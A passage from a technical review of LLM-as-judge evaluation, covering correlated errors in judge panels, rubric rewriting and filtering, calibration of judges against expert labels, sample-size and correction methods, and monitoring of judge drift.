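In Kohli's study, using judges from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. The mean error correlation was 0.39 between model families and about 0.44 within them. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Changing the prompt's wording, reordering the labels and raising the temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.94 independent votes.

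*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found a larger benefit from variety. Its panel had 21 configurations, some of which used the same model with different prompts. Error correlations averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and the whole panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. It still outperformed every one of its members, so a panel can be useful even with few effective votes.

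Repeated votes from one model add the least information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes by the same Qwen3 model on one benchmark. At a correlation of 0.95, nine votes provide about as much information as 1.05 independent votes. Errors were less correlated between votes by a MiniMax model, at 0.66 to 0.71. Panels that mixed model families also fell short of what independent votes would have achieved.

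Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended Kohli's panel to 32 judges on the same three tasks with 100 human labels. It was still worth only 1.97 to 2.23 votes. They also asked a question closer to the subject of dissent, which is how many randomly chosen people it would take to estimate the human proportions as accurately as the panel does. If people's label shares on an item are p, then the shares among m random people miss them by an expected squared distance of

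(1 − sum of p² over the labels) ÷ m.

For shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the numerator is 0.54, so three people would miss by 0.18 on average. A panel whose votes also miss by 0.18 is equivalent to three people. By this measure, the 32 judges were equivalent to 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three tasks, and adding more judges like them would raise those figures to at most 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. A researcher who wants to know how contested an answer is could learn as much from about four people as from the panel.

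Li and colleagues made panels of five or seven judges slightly more accurate by replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with weaker ones that made different mistakes. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, but they needed the correct answers to find the right swaps.

### A three-way comparison for each criterion

None of these tasks used a rubric. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared judges and people on three criteria, using answers to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five judges (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) scored the same 1,182 answers on each criterion. For each criterion, the researchers calculated the average correlation between two judges, between a judge and a person, and between two people.

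| Criterion | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges are as consistent with each other as people are, but they agree with people much less than people agree with each other. The first column alone does not show this gap. On task quality, which covers requirements that anyone can check, most of the gap disappears.

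All three figures have to compare one rater with one other rater, because averaging the human labels would favour the judges, as it would in the matched human baseline. For task quality, a judge's correlation with one person is 0.418, but its correlation with the mean of the three people is 0.519, which is above the 0.474 between two people.

The three numbers also allow a simple test for noise. If judges and people were measuring the same quality, each with independent random errors, the judge–person correlation should be about

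√(judge–judge correlation × person–person correlation).

That gives 0.36 for linguistic acceptability, 0.36 for hallucinations and 0.50 for task quality. The actual figures are lower by 42%, 33% and 17%. Careless human scoring can't explain the shortfall by itself, because it would also lower the agreement between two people. Either the judges or the people must share something that the other group doesn't.

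In a possible example from Mukherjee and colleagues, the judges rewarded medically complete answers to some health questions, while people gave more weight to whether the advice was affordable and reassuring.

A larger panel moves closer to what the judges have in common, which may not be what people have in common. To measure this, the researchers held out one of three people and compared both that person and panels of different sizes with the average of the other two. They report the results as angles, whose cosines approximate the correlations.

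| Criterion | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges (extrapolated) | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Five judges do better than one person on task quality, and two are enough to do so. On the other criteria, even an unlimited number of similar judges would not quite match one person, though the extrapolated difference on hallucinations is tiny.

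The evidence for a contrast between subjective and checkable criteria is weaker than these tables suggest, because only one criterion is checkable. Counting hallucinations as subjective is also debatable, since whether an answer invents facts is in principle a factual question. The gap between judge–judge and judge–person agreement also varied by language, from 0.227 for Bengali to 0.005 for Telugu.

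On a second dataset, of health advice in three Indian languages, 14 AI judges chose the better of two answers. Kappa was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and human raters. But the released labels don't identify individual raters, so nobody can calculate how well the raters agreed with one another. The low kappa between judges and raters could therefore mean that the raters also disagreed among themselves.

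### Shared errors or unwritten conventions?

Judges built in different ways can still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared Jev with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 cells from seven public benchmarks. Jev is a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text.

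The test used the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident from each of seven datasets with ordered scores. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on those 84 cells, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, the expected share would be 50.3%. That baseline allows for judges that are generally strict. For example, if people gave an essay a 4 for grammar and Jev gave it a 3, the expected rate for Gemini is the share of other essays labelled 4 for grammar that Gemini scored 3.

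The result was similar for a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider. The language models repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's most confident errors. These errors were deliberately chosen as extreme cases. Across all of Jev's errors, the language models repeated its answer 19 to 34 percentage points more often than expected on six datasets and 9 points more often on the seventh.

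An "error" here is only a mismatch with a human label, and checking where a model confidently contradicts the label is also a good way to find bad labels. In datasets with several raters per cell, 62 of the 72 confident errors were on cells where the raters had disagreed with each other.

Bad labels can make independent judges look as if they share errors. Suppose nine judges are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no criterion, with completely independent errors, and 10% of the human labels are wrong at random. Whenever a label is wrong, nearly all the judges "err" together. Each judge appears to be wrong 18% of the time, and two judges appear to be wrong together 9% of the time, so their error correlation is

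(0.09 − 0.18 × 0.18) ÷ (0.18 × 0.82) = 0.39.

The formula then gives 2.18 votes for the panel, the same as in Kohli's study. Random mistakes probably don't explain Kohli's result, because each label there comes from 100 people. They are a more serious concern when each label comes from one to three raters, as it often does in studies of AI judges.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that, on all seven datasets, Jev and the three language models agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For datasets with several human raters, the table also shows how well one rater agreed with the others. All figures are weighted kappas, averaged over the criteria.

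| Dataset | Two judges | Judge and human label | One rater and the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners (ELLIPSE) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Chatbot turns (FED-Turn) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole chatbot dialogues (FED-Dialogue) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Long answers (LFQA) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Dialogue replies (USR Topical-Chat) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
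| Dialogue replies (USR PersonaChat) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The third column changes the meaning of the first two. On four datasets, the judges match the labels slightly better than a human rater matches the other raters. The judges' higher agreement with one another is then no sign of a shared fault, because the people may simply be noisier. (The comparison slightly favours the judges, since their label averages one more rating.)

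On the essays, by contrast, the human raters agree with each other fairly well, but the judges don't agree with them. The raters gave 36% of their scores at the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models each gave no more than about 4% there. The raters may have shared a convention about how good a learner's essay must be to earn a 4, and the written criteria may not have conveyed it. The judges read the researchers' version of the criteria, while the raters used the benchmark's original instructions.

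Even the rounding of labels affects how strict the Decider appears on this dataset. Nearly half of the labels fell midway between two scores, and the researchers rounded them up. On average, the Decider was 0.46 points too strict against the rounded labels and 0.23 points too strict against the unrounded means. If the researchers had rounded the midway labels down, it would have been neither too strict nor too lenient on average.

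Unwritten conventions can't be the whole explanation, because the Decider read the same text and, in one of its modes, gave the exact human score to 51.0% of the essay cells, about as often as a human rater did (51.4%). Rao and Callison-Burch can't explain this, and they say their data can't separate missing conventions from habits that the models share through training. They propose giving the same criteria to people who have not been trained as raters. If those people gave the same answers as the judges, the cause would be the wording of the criteria. If they agreed with the original raters, shared training would be the more likely cause.

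Human raters can also agree with each other but differ from experts, as SummEval's crowdworkers did. Narayanan found that neither summary length nor a general impression of quality explained the difference.

The cause of the shared answers matters less to a team that wants a second opinion. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that keeps Jev's confident verdicts and passes the rest to a language model. The system saved money, but when the second model was one of the three cheaper ones, it beat the best single judge's accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

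### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

A split among judges may mean that a criterion is badly worded, so an obvious remedy is to find the disputed clauses and clarify them. *Agreement Without Alignment* tested this on SummEval, on HealthBench's physician verdicts and on USR Topical-Chat. The procedure used no human labels:

1. A model broke each criterion into separate clauses. (HealthBench's 34 criteria stayed as they were.)
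2. Five judges marked a fifth of the data clause by clause.
3. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the clauses on which pairs of judges differed most often, up to five per criterion and never more than half. It saw the disputed items and the judges' reasons, and added examples where the judges had been unanimous.
4. The five judges scored the rest of the data with the old and new rubrics.

Almost any edit might help judges agree, particularly one that adds examples. So, as a control, the same model also rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from those not selected. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation, which took 129,770 requests. The judges were three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

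| Dataset | Judges' alpha: disputed clauses rewritten, compared with original | Judges' alpha: disputed clauses, compared with random clauses | Agreement with humans: disputed clauses, compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
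| USR Topical-Chat | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

The brackets give 95% intervals before correction for multiple tests. Agreement with humans means rank correlation on SummEval and USR, and macro F1 on HealthBench.

On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses clearly brought the judges closer together, and rewriting random clauses didn't. But the judges moved no closer to the experts. For example, suppose a clause has two readings. The experts and three of the five judges use the first, and the other two judges use the second. A model that has never seen the experts' scores might write the second reading into the rubric. All five judges would then agree with each other but not with the experts.

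Neither of the other datasets showed a significant effect. On HealthBench, the procedure rewrote only five of the 34 criteria and found no suitable examples for any of them. Those five covered 15% of the test items, so even a large improvement on them could have been too small to detect in the overall result. The fall in human agreement on HealthBench was not significant after correction. On USR, the judges already agreed well on several criteria.

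In all three datasets, agreement with humans was lower after rewriting the disputed clauses than after rewriting random ones, by 0.022 on SummEval, 0.007 on HealthBench and 0.012 on USR. All three intervals include zero, though the SummEval interval only barely does.

Clarification may still be useful despite these results. The intervals are consistent with a small gain, and the main comparison with humans used the combined score of all five judges. Combining scores may cancel out some differences in how individual judges read a clause, so clearer wording could help a team that uses a single judge even if it doesn't change the panel's result. The editor also came from the same model family as three of the judges, and may have written in a way that those judges interpret similarly.

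In a preliminary check, two judges agreed on a wrong answer. Any reply that asks the user for more information fails one HealthBench criterion, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both marked a reply containing only such questions as meeting it. Haiku's explanation was correct that the reply failed, but it treated failing as what the criterion required. An expert who looked at that one cell would know which way to correct the wording, but the judges' agreement did not indicate an error.

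### Dropping the criteria that judges dispute

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use the same signal differently. They remove disputed criteria instead of rewriting them. Each criterion gets a score of

(1 + number of answers on which all judges agree) ÷ (2 + number of answers),

and the strictest version of the filter keeps only criteria that score at least 0.80. A criterion on which the judges are unanimous for 17 of 20 answers scores 18 ÷ 22 = 0.82 and stays. With 15 of 20 it scores 0.73 and goes. The method needs at least three judges.

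On JudgmentBench, a collection of legal tasks with human labels, this filter raised the kappa between the judges' majority vote and the humans from 0.604 to 0.743. Judges therefore seem less reliable on criteria where they disagree with each other, which fits Kohli's finding that split panels are wrong more often.

The result doesn't contradict *Agreement Without Alignment*, because dropping a criterion leaves the judges' other verdicts unchanged. Suppose a panel matches experts on 95% of answers for one criterion and 65% for another, with equal numbers of answers. Dropping the second criterion raises overall agreement with experts from 80% to 95%, although the panel is no better at judging. If the team rewrote that criterion instead, the judges might stop disagreeing with each other but still match experts on only 65% of answers, and the team would no longer have their disagreement as a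 warning.

The size of the gain may be overstated. Chen and colleagues say that the filter needs no human labels, but they also describe the JudgmentBench panel as a mixture of humans and language models. If human votes helped decide which criteria to keep, some of the improvement is circular. The correlation between a criterion's score and its agreement with humans was also only 0.127. The gains on financial tasks don't resolve these doubts, because a language model produced the reference labels for those tasks.

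The filter also can't detect an error that all the judges share. On JudgmentBench, the judges marked criteria as met 56–63% of the time, compared with 47% for the humans. If every judge is too lenient on a criterion in the same way, that criterion gets a perfect score and stays in the rubric.

Removing criteria also changes what the overall score measures. On two sets of financial tasks, the strictest filter discarded more than half of the criteria (338 of 624 and 114 of 195). Some of those may have been badly written, but others may have covered important qualities that are hard to judge, such as whether a recommendation suits a particular client. A higher kappa on the remaining criteria is not evidence that the judges can assess the discarded ones.

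## How is a judge calibrated against expert labels, criterion by criterion?

Agreement among judges doesn't show whether their verdicts are right, so a team that wants to rely on a judge needs experts to label some of the same answers. Calibration means using those labels to measure the judge's errors on each criterion and deciding what to do about them. The team can accept the judge, correct its averages, reword the criterion, or have people grade that criterion instead.

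Calibration mainly takes expert time, so it makes sense to remove unusable judges first. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) checked five judges that scored an AI coach for dental hygiene students, looking for missing, off-scale, duplicated or constant scores. They found truncated answers from one coaching model, and hallucination warnings from one judge that none of the others supported.

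### Choosing the items

If 90% of answers meet a criterion, a random sample of 100 contains only about ten that don't. A judge that correctly fails eight of those ten has a specificity of 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 49% to 94%. If it correctly fails 40 out of 50, the interval narrows to 67–89%.

Collot and colleagues point out that nobody knows which answers fail until someone has labelled them. One shortcut is to use the judge to find likely failures. Suppose the judge passes 880 of 1,000 answers and fails 120, and experts label 60 from each group.

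| | Experts say "met" | Experts say "not met" |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says "met" (60 of 880) | 57 | 3 |
| Judge says "not met" (60 of 120) | 20 | 40 |

Specificity appears to be 40 ÷ 43, or 93%. But a team that oversamples in this way has to reweight the counts, because each answer in the first row represents almost 15 answers and each in the second row only two. Reweighting gives counts of 836, 44, 40 and 80, which lowers the estimate of specificity to 80 ÷ 124, or 65%, and raises sensitivity from 74% to 95%.

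Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, suggest starting with a pilot of about ten answers of each kind and then dividing the remaining labels roughly as follows:

"not met" labels ÷ "met" labels = (1 ÷ judge's "met" rate − 1) × √((1 − specificity) ÷ (1 − sensitivity)).

For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity that passes 42% of answers, this gives 2.4 "not met" labels for every "met" label.

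### Collecting and dividing the labels

At least three experts should label each item, without discussing it or seeing the judge's verdicts. They should be people whose standard the judge is meant to follow.

The team should use one part of the labels to choose prompts, thresholds and judges, and keep the rest for the final test. All answers to the same conversation should go in the same part. Otherwise, a prompt tuned on one answer could be tested on another answer to the same conversation, which would make the test too easy.

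The rubric's format is one thing to try out on the first part. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five formats on four collections that experts had scored. The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from the expert score, as a percentage of the scale.

| Format | Student essays | Replies to harmful requests | Biology answers | AI agents ordering DNA |
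|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one prompt | 13.4% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 13.1% | 43.6% | 12.9% | 13.3% |
| One item per call, then added up | – | – | 14.4% | 8.6% |
| Weighted sub-criteria | 13.6% | 23.5% | – | – |
| Automatically tuned prompt | 20.2% | 46.9% | 12.2% | 18.8% |

The simplest format was the best or close to it everywhere. Some smaller models did better with one item per call, which cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers from 26.3% to 15.5%. The study's headline improvement of 9 to 25 percentage points comes from a comparison with weaker models that used the same simple format, so it reflects the choice of model more than the rubric.

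The automatic tuning and the sub-criterion weights relied on synthetic examples, and Dev and colleagues suspect that both overfitted to them, which is a reason to tune on real expert labels. The study tested only older models and measured only total scores, in which errors on different items can cancel out. Its results therefore don't conflict with the evidence that separate calls reduce halo.

### How many labels are enough?

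A 95% interval for kappa is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 100 answers, evenly divided labels and 85% agreement, kappa is 0.70 ± 0.14. If instead 90% of the labels are "met" and agreement is 90%, kappa is 0.44 ± 0.33, a range from nearly useless to very good agreement. Narrowing the interval to ±0.10 takes about 200 answers in the first case and 1,070 in the second.

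These figures assume that the answers are independent. Suppose the 100 answers are four replies to each of 25 conversations, and the judge's errors on replies to the same conversation have a correlation of 0.3. The formula used for effective votes then gives 100 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.3), or about 53 independent answers, so ±0.14 becomes ±0.19. A bootstrap that resamples whole conversations accounts for this correlation automatically.

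A long rubric also gives a judge many chances to pass by luck. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of passing a judge that should fail, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass it. The Bonferroni correction, which Dev and colleagues used for their 20 comparisons, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 20 criteria, this makes each interval about 54% wider, and restoring the original width takes 2.4 times as many labels.

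The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p ≤ 0.05 × rank ÷ number of tests.

That result and all those before it count as findings, and on average no more than about 5% of findings should be false. This is a sensible way to flag criteria for a closer look, since a false alarm only takes up some expert time. Approving a judge for unsupervised use requires a Bonferroni or Holm correction.

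### Accept, correct, reword or keep people

Suppose experts have labelled enough answers on four criteria to make the intervals narrow.

| Criterion | Kappa between experts | Judge's sensitivity | Judge's specificity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises seeing a doctor | 0.85 | 95% | 93% | Accept |
| Explains side effects | 0.80 | 40% | 95% | Correct the average |
| Shows empathy | 0.20 | 70% | 65% | Reword and relabel |
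| Spots a drug interaction | 0.80 | 55% | 55% | Keep human review |

DeShong and colleagues propose keeping a judge if its agreement with experts is "not distinguishable" from the experts' agreement with each other, but they have not yet carried out this step. A smaller sample makes this rule easier to pass, because a wide interval for the difference can include zero even when the judge falls far short. It is safer to set the largest acceptable shortfall in advance and require the whole interval to stay within it.

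*MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating models in high-stakes fields, calculates Krippendorff's alpha among human reviewers for each dimension. If alpha falls below a threshold the team has chosen, the team may treat this as a sign that the rubric is ambiguous and reword it before using the human scores. But a low alpha can also come from lopsided labels or a real difference of professional opinion, so the team should read some disputed answers first. Rewording the rubric to make the judges agree is not enough, as the SummEval experiment showed.

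### Correcting an average

A judge that recognises 40% of the answers that meet a criterion and 95% of those that don't will report far too few "met" answers. If the true rate is 80%, it reports 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 33%. (The judges in the co-scientist study were about as strict.) Solving that equation for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

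Here the formula gives (0.33 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.40 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.28 ÷ 0.35 = 80%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978, and epidemiologists have long used it to correct for imperfect medical tests.

The correction fixes the average but doesn't correct individual verdicts. In this example, 72% of the judge's "not met" verdicts are wrong, and the formula doesn't identify which ones. Changing every "not met" verdict to "met" would raise the judge's accuracy from 51% to 80%, but the judge would then pass every answer.

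Dividing by 0.35 also makes every sampling error almost three times as large. If experts label 200 random answers, and the judge scores so many others that its own rate is practically exact, the corrected rate still has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The experts' 200 labels alone would give the true rate to within 5.5 points, so the team would do better to ignore the judge.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge is better than the labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and higher if the true rate is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

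In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. But the corrected rate in that example is zero, and a rate can't be negative, so the interval extends only upward. With the same judge (90% sensitivity, 70% specificity) and a true rate of 50%, estimating the rate to within plus or minus 5 points takes about 640 labels, compared with about 380 for experts alone.

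Prediction-powered inference avoids most of this loss of precision:

estimate = experts' rate in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in the labelled sample).

The weight λ depends on how well the judge predicts the experts' labels. For the strict judge it is about 0.25, and the margin becomes 5.3 points, slightly smaller than with the labels alone. If the judge were useless, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would be the experts' rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared the two methods and found this one more precise, as Fiedler (2026) reports in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. However, Lee and colleagues show that this method can be biased if the true rate differs between the labelled sample and the other answers. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works in that case, provided the judge's error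 rates stay the same.

Rare labels need particular care. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs drawn from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, using a bootstrap that resampled whole papers and accounted for uncertainty in both error rates.

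With three false alarms out of 94, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. If GPT-5.4 had called 10% of the pairs similar, the corrected share would be 8% using the observed false-alarm rate, about 10% using a rate of 1%, and about 1% using a rate of 9%.

On ordered scales, a team can replace each judge score with the average expert score for the answers that received it. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* used isotonic regression, a version of this method that never maps a higher judge score to a lower expert score, and based it on 330 expert evaluations. If experts average 3.4 on answers the judges scored 3 but 3.2 on an equal number the judges scored 4, both groups get 3.3. This corrects the judges' strictness and uneven use of the scale, but it can't put wrongly ranked answers in the right order.

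### Comparing two systems

The correction can make a comparison between systems less accurate if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose systems A and B both meet a criterion 80% of the time. The judge has a specificity of 90% for both, but its sensitivity is 80% for A and 60% for B, perhaps because B's answers are less explicit. The judge therefore passes 66% of A's answers and 50% of B's. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 80% and 57%, so a false gap of 16 points grows to 23.

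Fiedler found a severe real case in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was in fact 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives the estimated difference in points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| One correction for both systems | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
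| Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| Separate prediction-powered estimates | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The shared correction ranked the worse system higher, with high confidence. Mistral Large was much better at marking Qwen's answers (Youden's J of 0.38) than Gemma 3's (0.09). Only the prediction-powered estimates ranked the better system higher, and they overstated its lead.

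Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, along with the difference and its interval. Even when that interval includes zero, a shared correction can still misstate the gap between two systems. On mathematics questions, the two systems were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was not significant for either judge, yet the shared correction with Mistral Large scored Gemma 3 significantly lower, by 8.9 points. If two systems are close, a team needs separate expert labels for each.

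### DistressBench

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) follows much of this procedure, using 718 simulated conversations with users in crisis over suicide or self-harm. Clinicians wrote or revised 6,901 yes-or-no criteria for the replies, and each criterion belongs to one conversation and one of seven dimensions.

For calibration, the researchers drew 75 conversations, balanced by type of crisis, age group and other features, and collected replies from four models. Three licensed clinicians independently labelled every reply on every criterion, which produced 2,908 consensus judgments. The researchers then compared all 455 possible three-judge panels from 15 candidate models and chose Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

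The panel's majority verdict agreed with the individual clinicians at an average kappa of 0.732, compared with 0.640 between two clinicians. A majority of three votes is less noisy than one clinician's verdict, so Rein and colleagues don't conclude that the panel is more expert.

Because the researchers had used the same labels to choose the best of 455 panels and to evaluate it, they repeated the selection 75 times, each time leaving out one conversation and testing the chosen panel on it. Kappa was 0.726 on these held-out conversations, so the choice of panel had inflated the original result very little.

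The next table gives the results by dimension. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how often a second clinician gives the rarer label when the first does.

| Dimension | Share "met" | Clinicians: raw agreement | Clinicians: kappa | Panel and clinician: kappa | Clinicians: agreement on rarer label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources | 64% | 89.5% | 0.771 | 0.845 | 85% |
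| De-escalation | 45% | 80.9% | 0.614 | 0.673 | 79% |
| Compassion | 75% | 79.7% | 0.457 | 0.575 | 59% |
| Identifying the distress | 75% | 75.1% | 0.332 | 0.488 | 50% |
| No harmful content | 85% | 84.4% | 0.387 | 0.525 | 48% |
| Disclaimers | 5% | 92.8% | 0.274 | 0.554 | 31% |
| No moralizing | 90% | 85.9% | 0.206 | 0.282 | 28% |

The panel has a higher kappa than the clinicians on every dimension, but the pooled kappas overstate the usual level of agreement. The average kappa across the seven dimensions is 0.563 for the panel and 0.434 for the clinicians. Rein and colleagues attribute the low kappas on moralizing and disclaimers mainly to imbalanced labels, and consider Gwet's AC1 more accurate for those two dimensions. But when one clinician says a reply moralizes, a second agrees only 28% of the time.

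The dimension for identifying distress is a good candidate for rewording. Clinicians didn't disagree more when the distress was subtle, or less when the criteria quoted the user's words. They probably disagreed because the instructions left unclear whether a reply must name the crisis or may simply act on it. Clinicians also separately rated the safety of each turn, but their agreement was close to chance, with a kappa of about 0.03, and the researchers dropped those ratings.

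Disclaimers, or statements that the chatbot is no substitute for professional care, show why each label needs enough cases. The calibration set probably has only 15 or so "met" labels for disclaimers. Without the disclaimer dimension, the chosen panel falls from first to 14th of the 455 panels. On the full benchmark, one model met 84.6% of the disclaimer criteria, while the median model met 8.3%. The calibration replies rarely included an adequate disclaimer, so they are weak evidence of how accurately the panel scores a model that usually gives one. A panel of three other judges put the gap between the best and the median model at 59 points, while the original panel put it at 77.

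No criterion had more than four replies in the calibration set, far too few for its own table of errors. DistressBench therefore calibrates by dimension rather than by criterion, and the panel could still misread particular criteria.

### Sending verdicts to people

Some criteria will need human review, but not necessarily of every answer. For the strict judge with 40% sensitivity and 95% specificity, 97% of "met" verdicts are right when 80% of answers actually meet the criterion. A team could accept those verdicts and have experts check only the "not met" ones, which make up 67% of answers. If the experts are always right, errors remain in 1% of all answers. Unlike the correction formula, this corrects individual verdicts, and experts review a third fewer answers than if they checked them all. These percentages depend on how many answers actually meet the criterion, so the team should also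 check a random sample of the verdicts it accepts.

Another option is to let judges say when they are unsure. Rao and Callison-Burch built a "cannot assess" verdict into Autorubric for criteria on which an answer gives too little information. There is little evidence so far on whether abstentions on individual criteria identify the verdicts a judge would get wrong. Disagreement among judges is also an imperfect signal, since judges can agree on many of the answers that divide people. Before relying on abstentions or disagreement, a team can use its held-out labels to count how many of the judge's errors each signal would have sent to a person for review.

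### When the judge or the answers change

*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a way to tell whether the judge or the system under test has changed. The judge regularly re-scores items from a fixed set with human labels. Because the items are fixed, any lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. If only the scores of new answers shift, the answers have changed.

A judge can also become less accurate when users start asking different things, even if the model hasn't changed. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift". It induced drift in two judge models and found that repeatedly revising the prompt could restore performance, though the best method and timing depended on the model and the cost.

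Detecting this kind of drift takes fresh human labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service that has people label about 300 new explanations a week, including some that the judge rejected. The judge has to stay within a band that widens when the human raters disagree more, and it did so in every week of a large online test. The band allows for difficult items, but careless human labelling would widen it too. The weekly reviews also uncovered recurring faults that barely affected agreement but required changes to the rubric.

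A new version of a judge needs testing before it replaces the old one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared old and new versions of three open models on 348 machine-learning proposals. Qwen became more lenient, while Gemma became stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The new Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score but wrote a different explanation for each. Between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed between versions, 12 to 35 percentage points more than when the same version scored the proposals twice.

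Zhang and Yang propose auditing a new judge with about 200 calls on items of known quality. If the judge gives nearly everything the same score, the team should not use it. If the ranking of items has changed more than it does between runs of one version, the team should rescore everything or keep the old judge. If only the overall level of scores has moved, recalibration is enough. Zhang and Yang set the exact thresholds after seeing some of the data, and the boundaries between these cases are not sharp. On the full pool, even Qwen's ranking changed more than repeated runs would explain, although they treat Qwen mainly as a case of changed level.

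Their audit uses overall scores, but a team with expert labels can run a similar one on each criterion. The team has the new version of the judge score the labelled answers, then recalculates its sensitivity and specificity. This takes no new expert time, as long as those answers still resemble the ones the judge will score.
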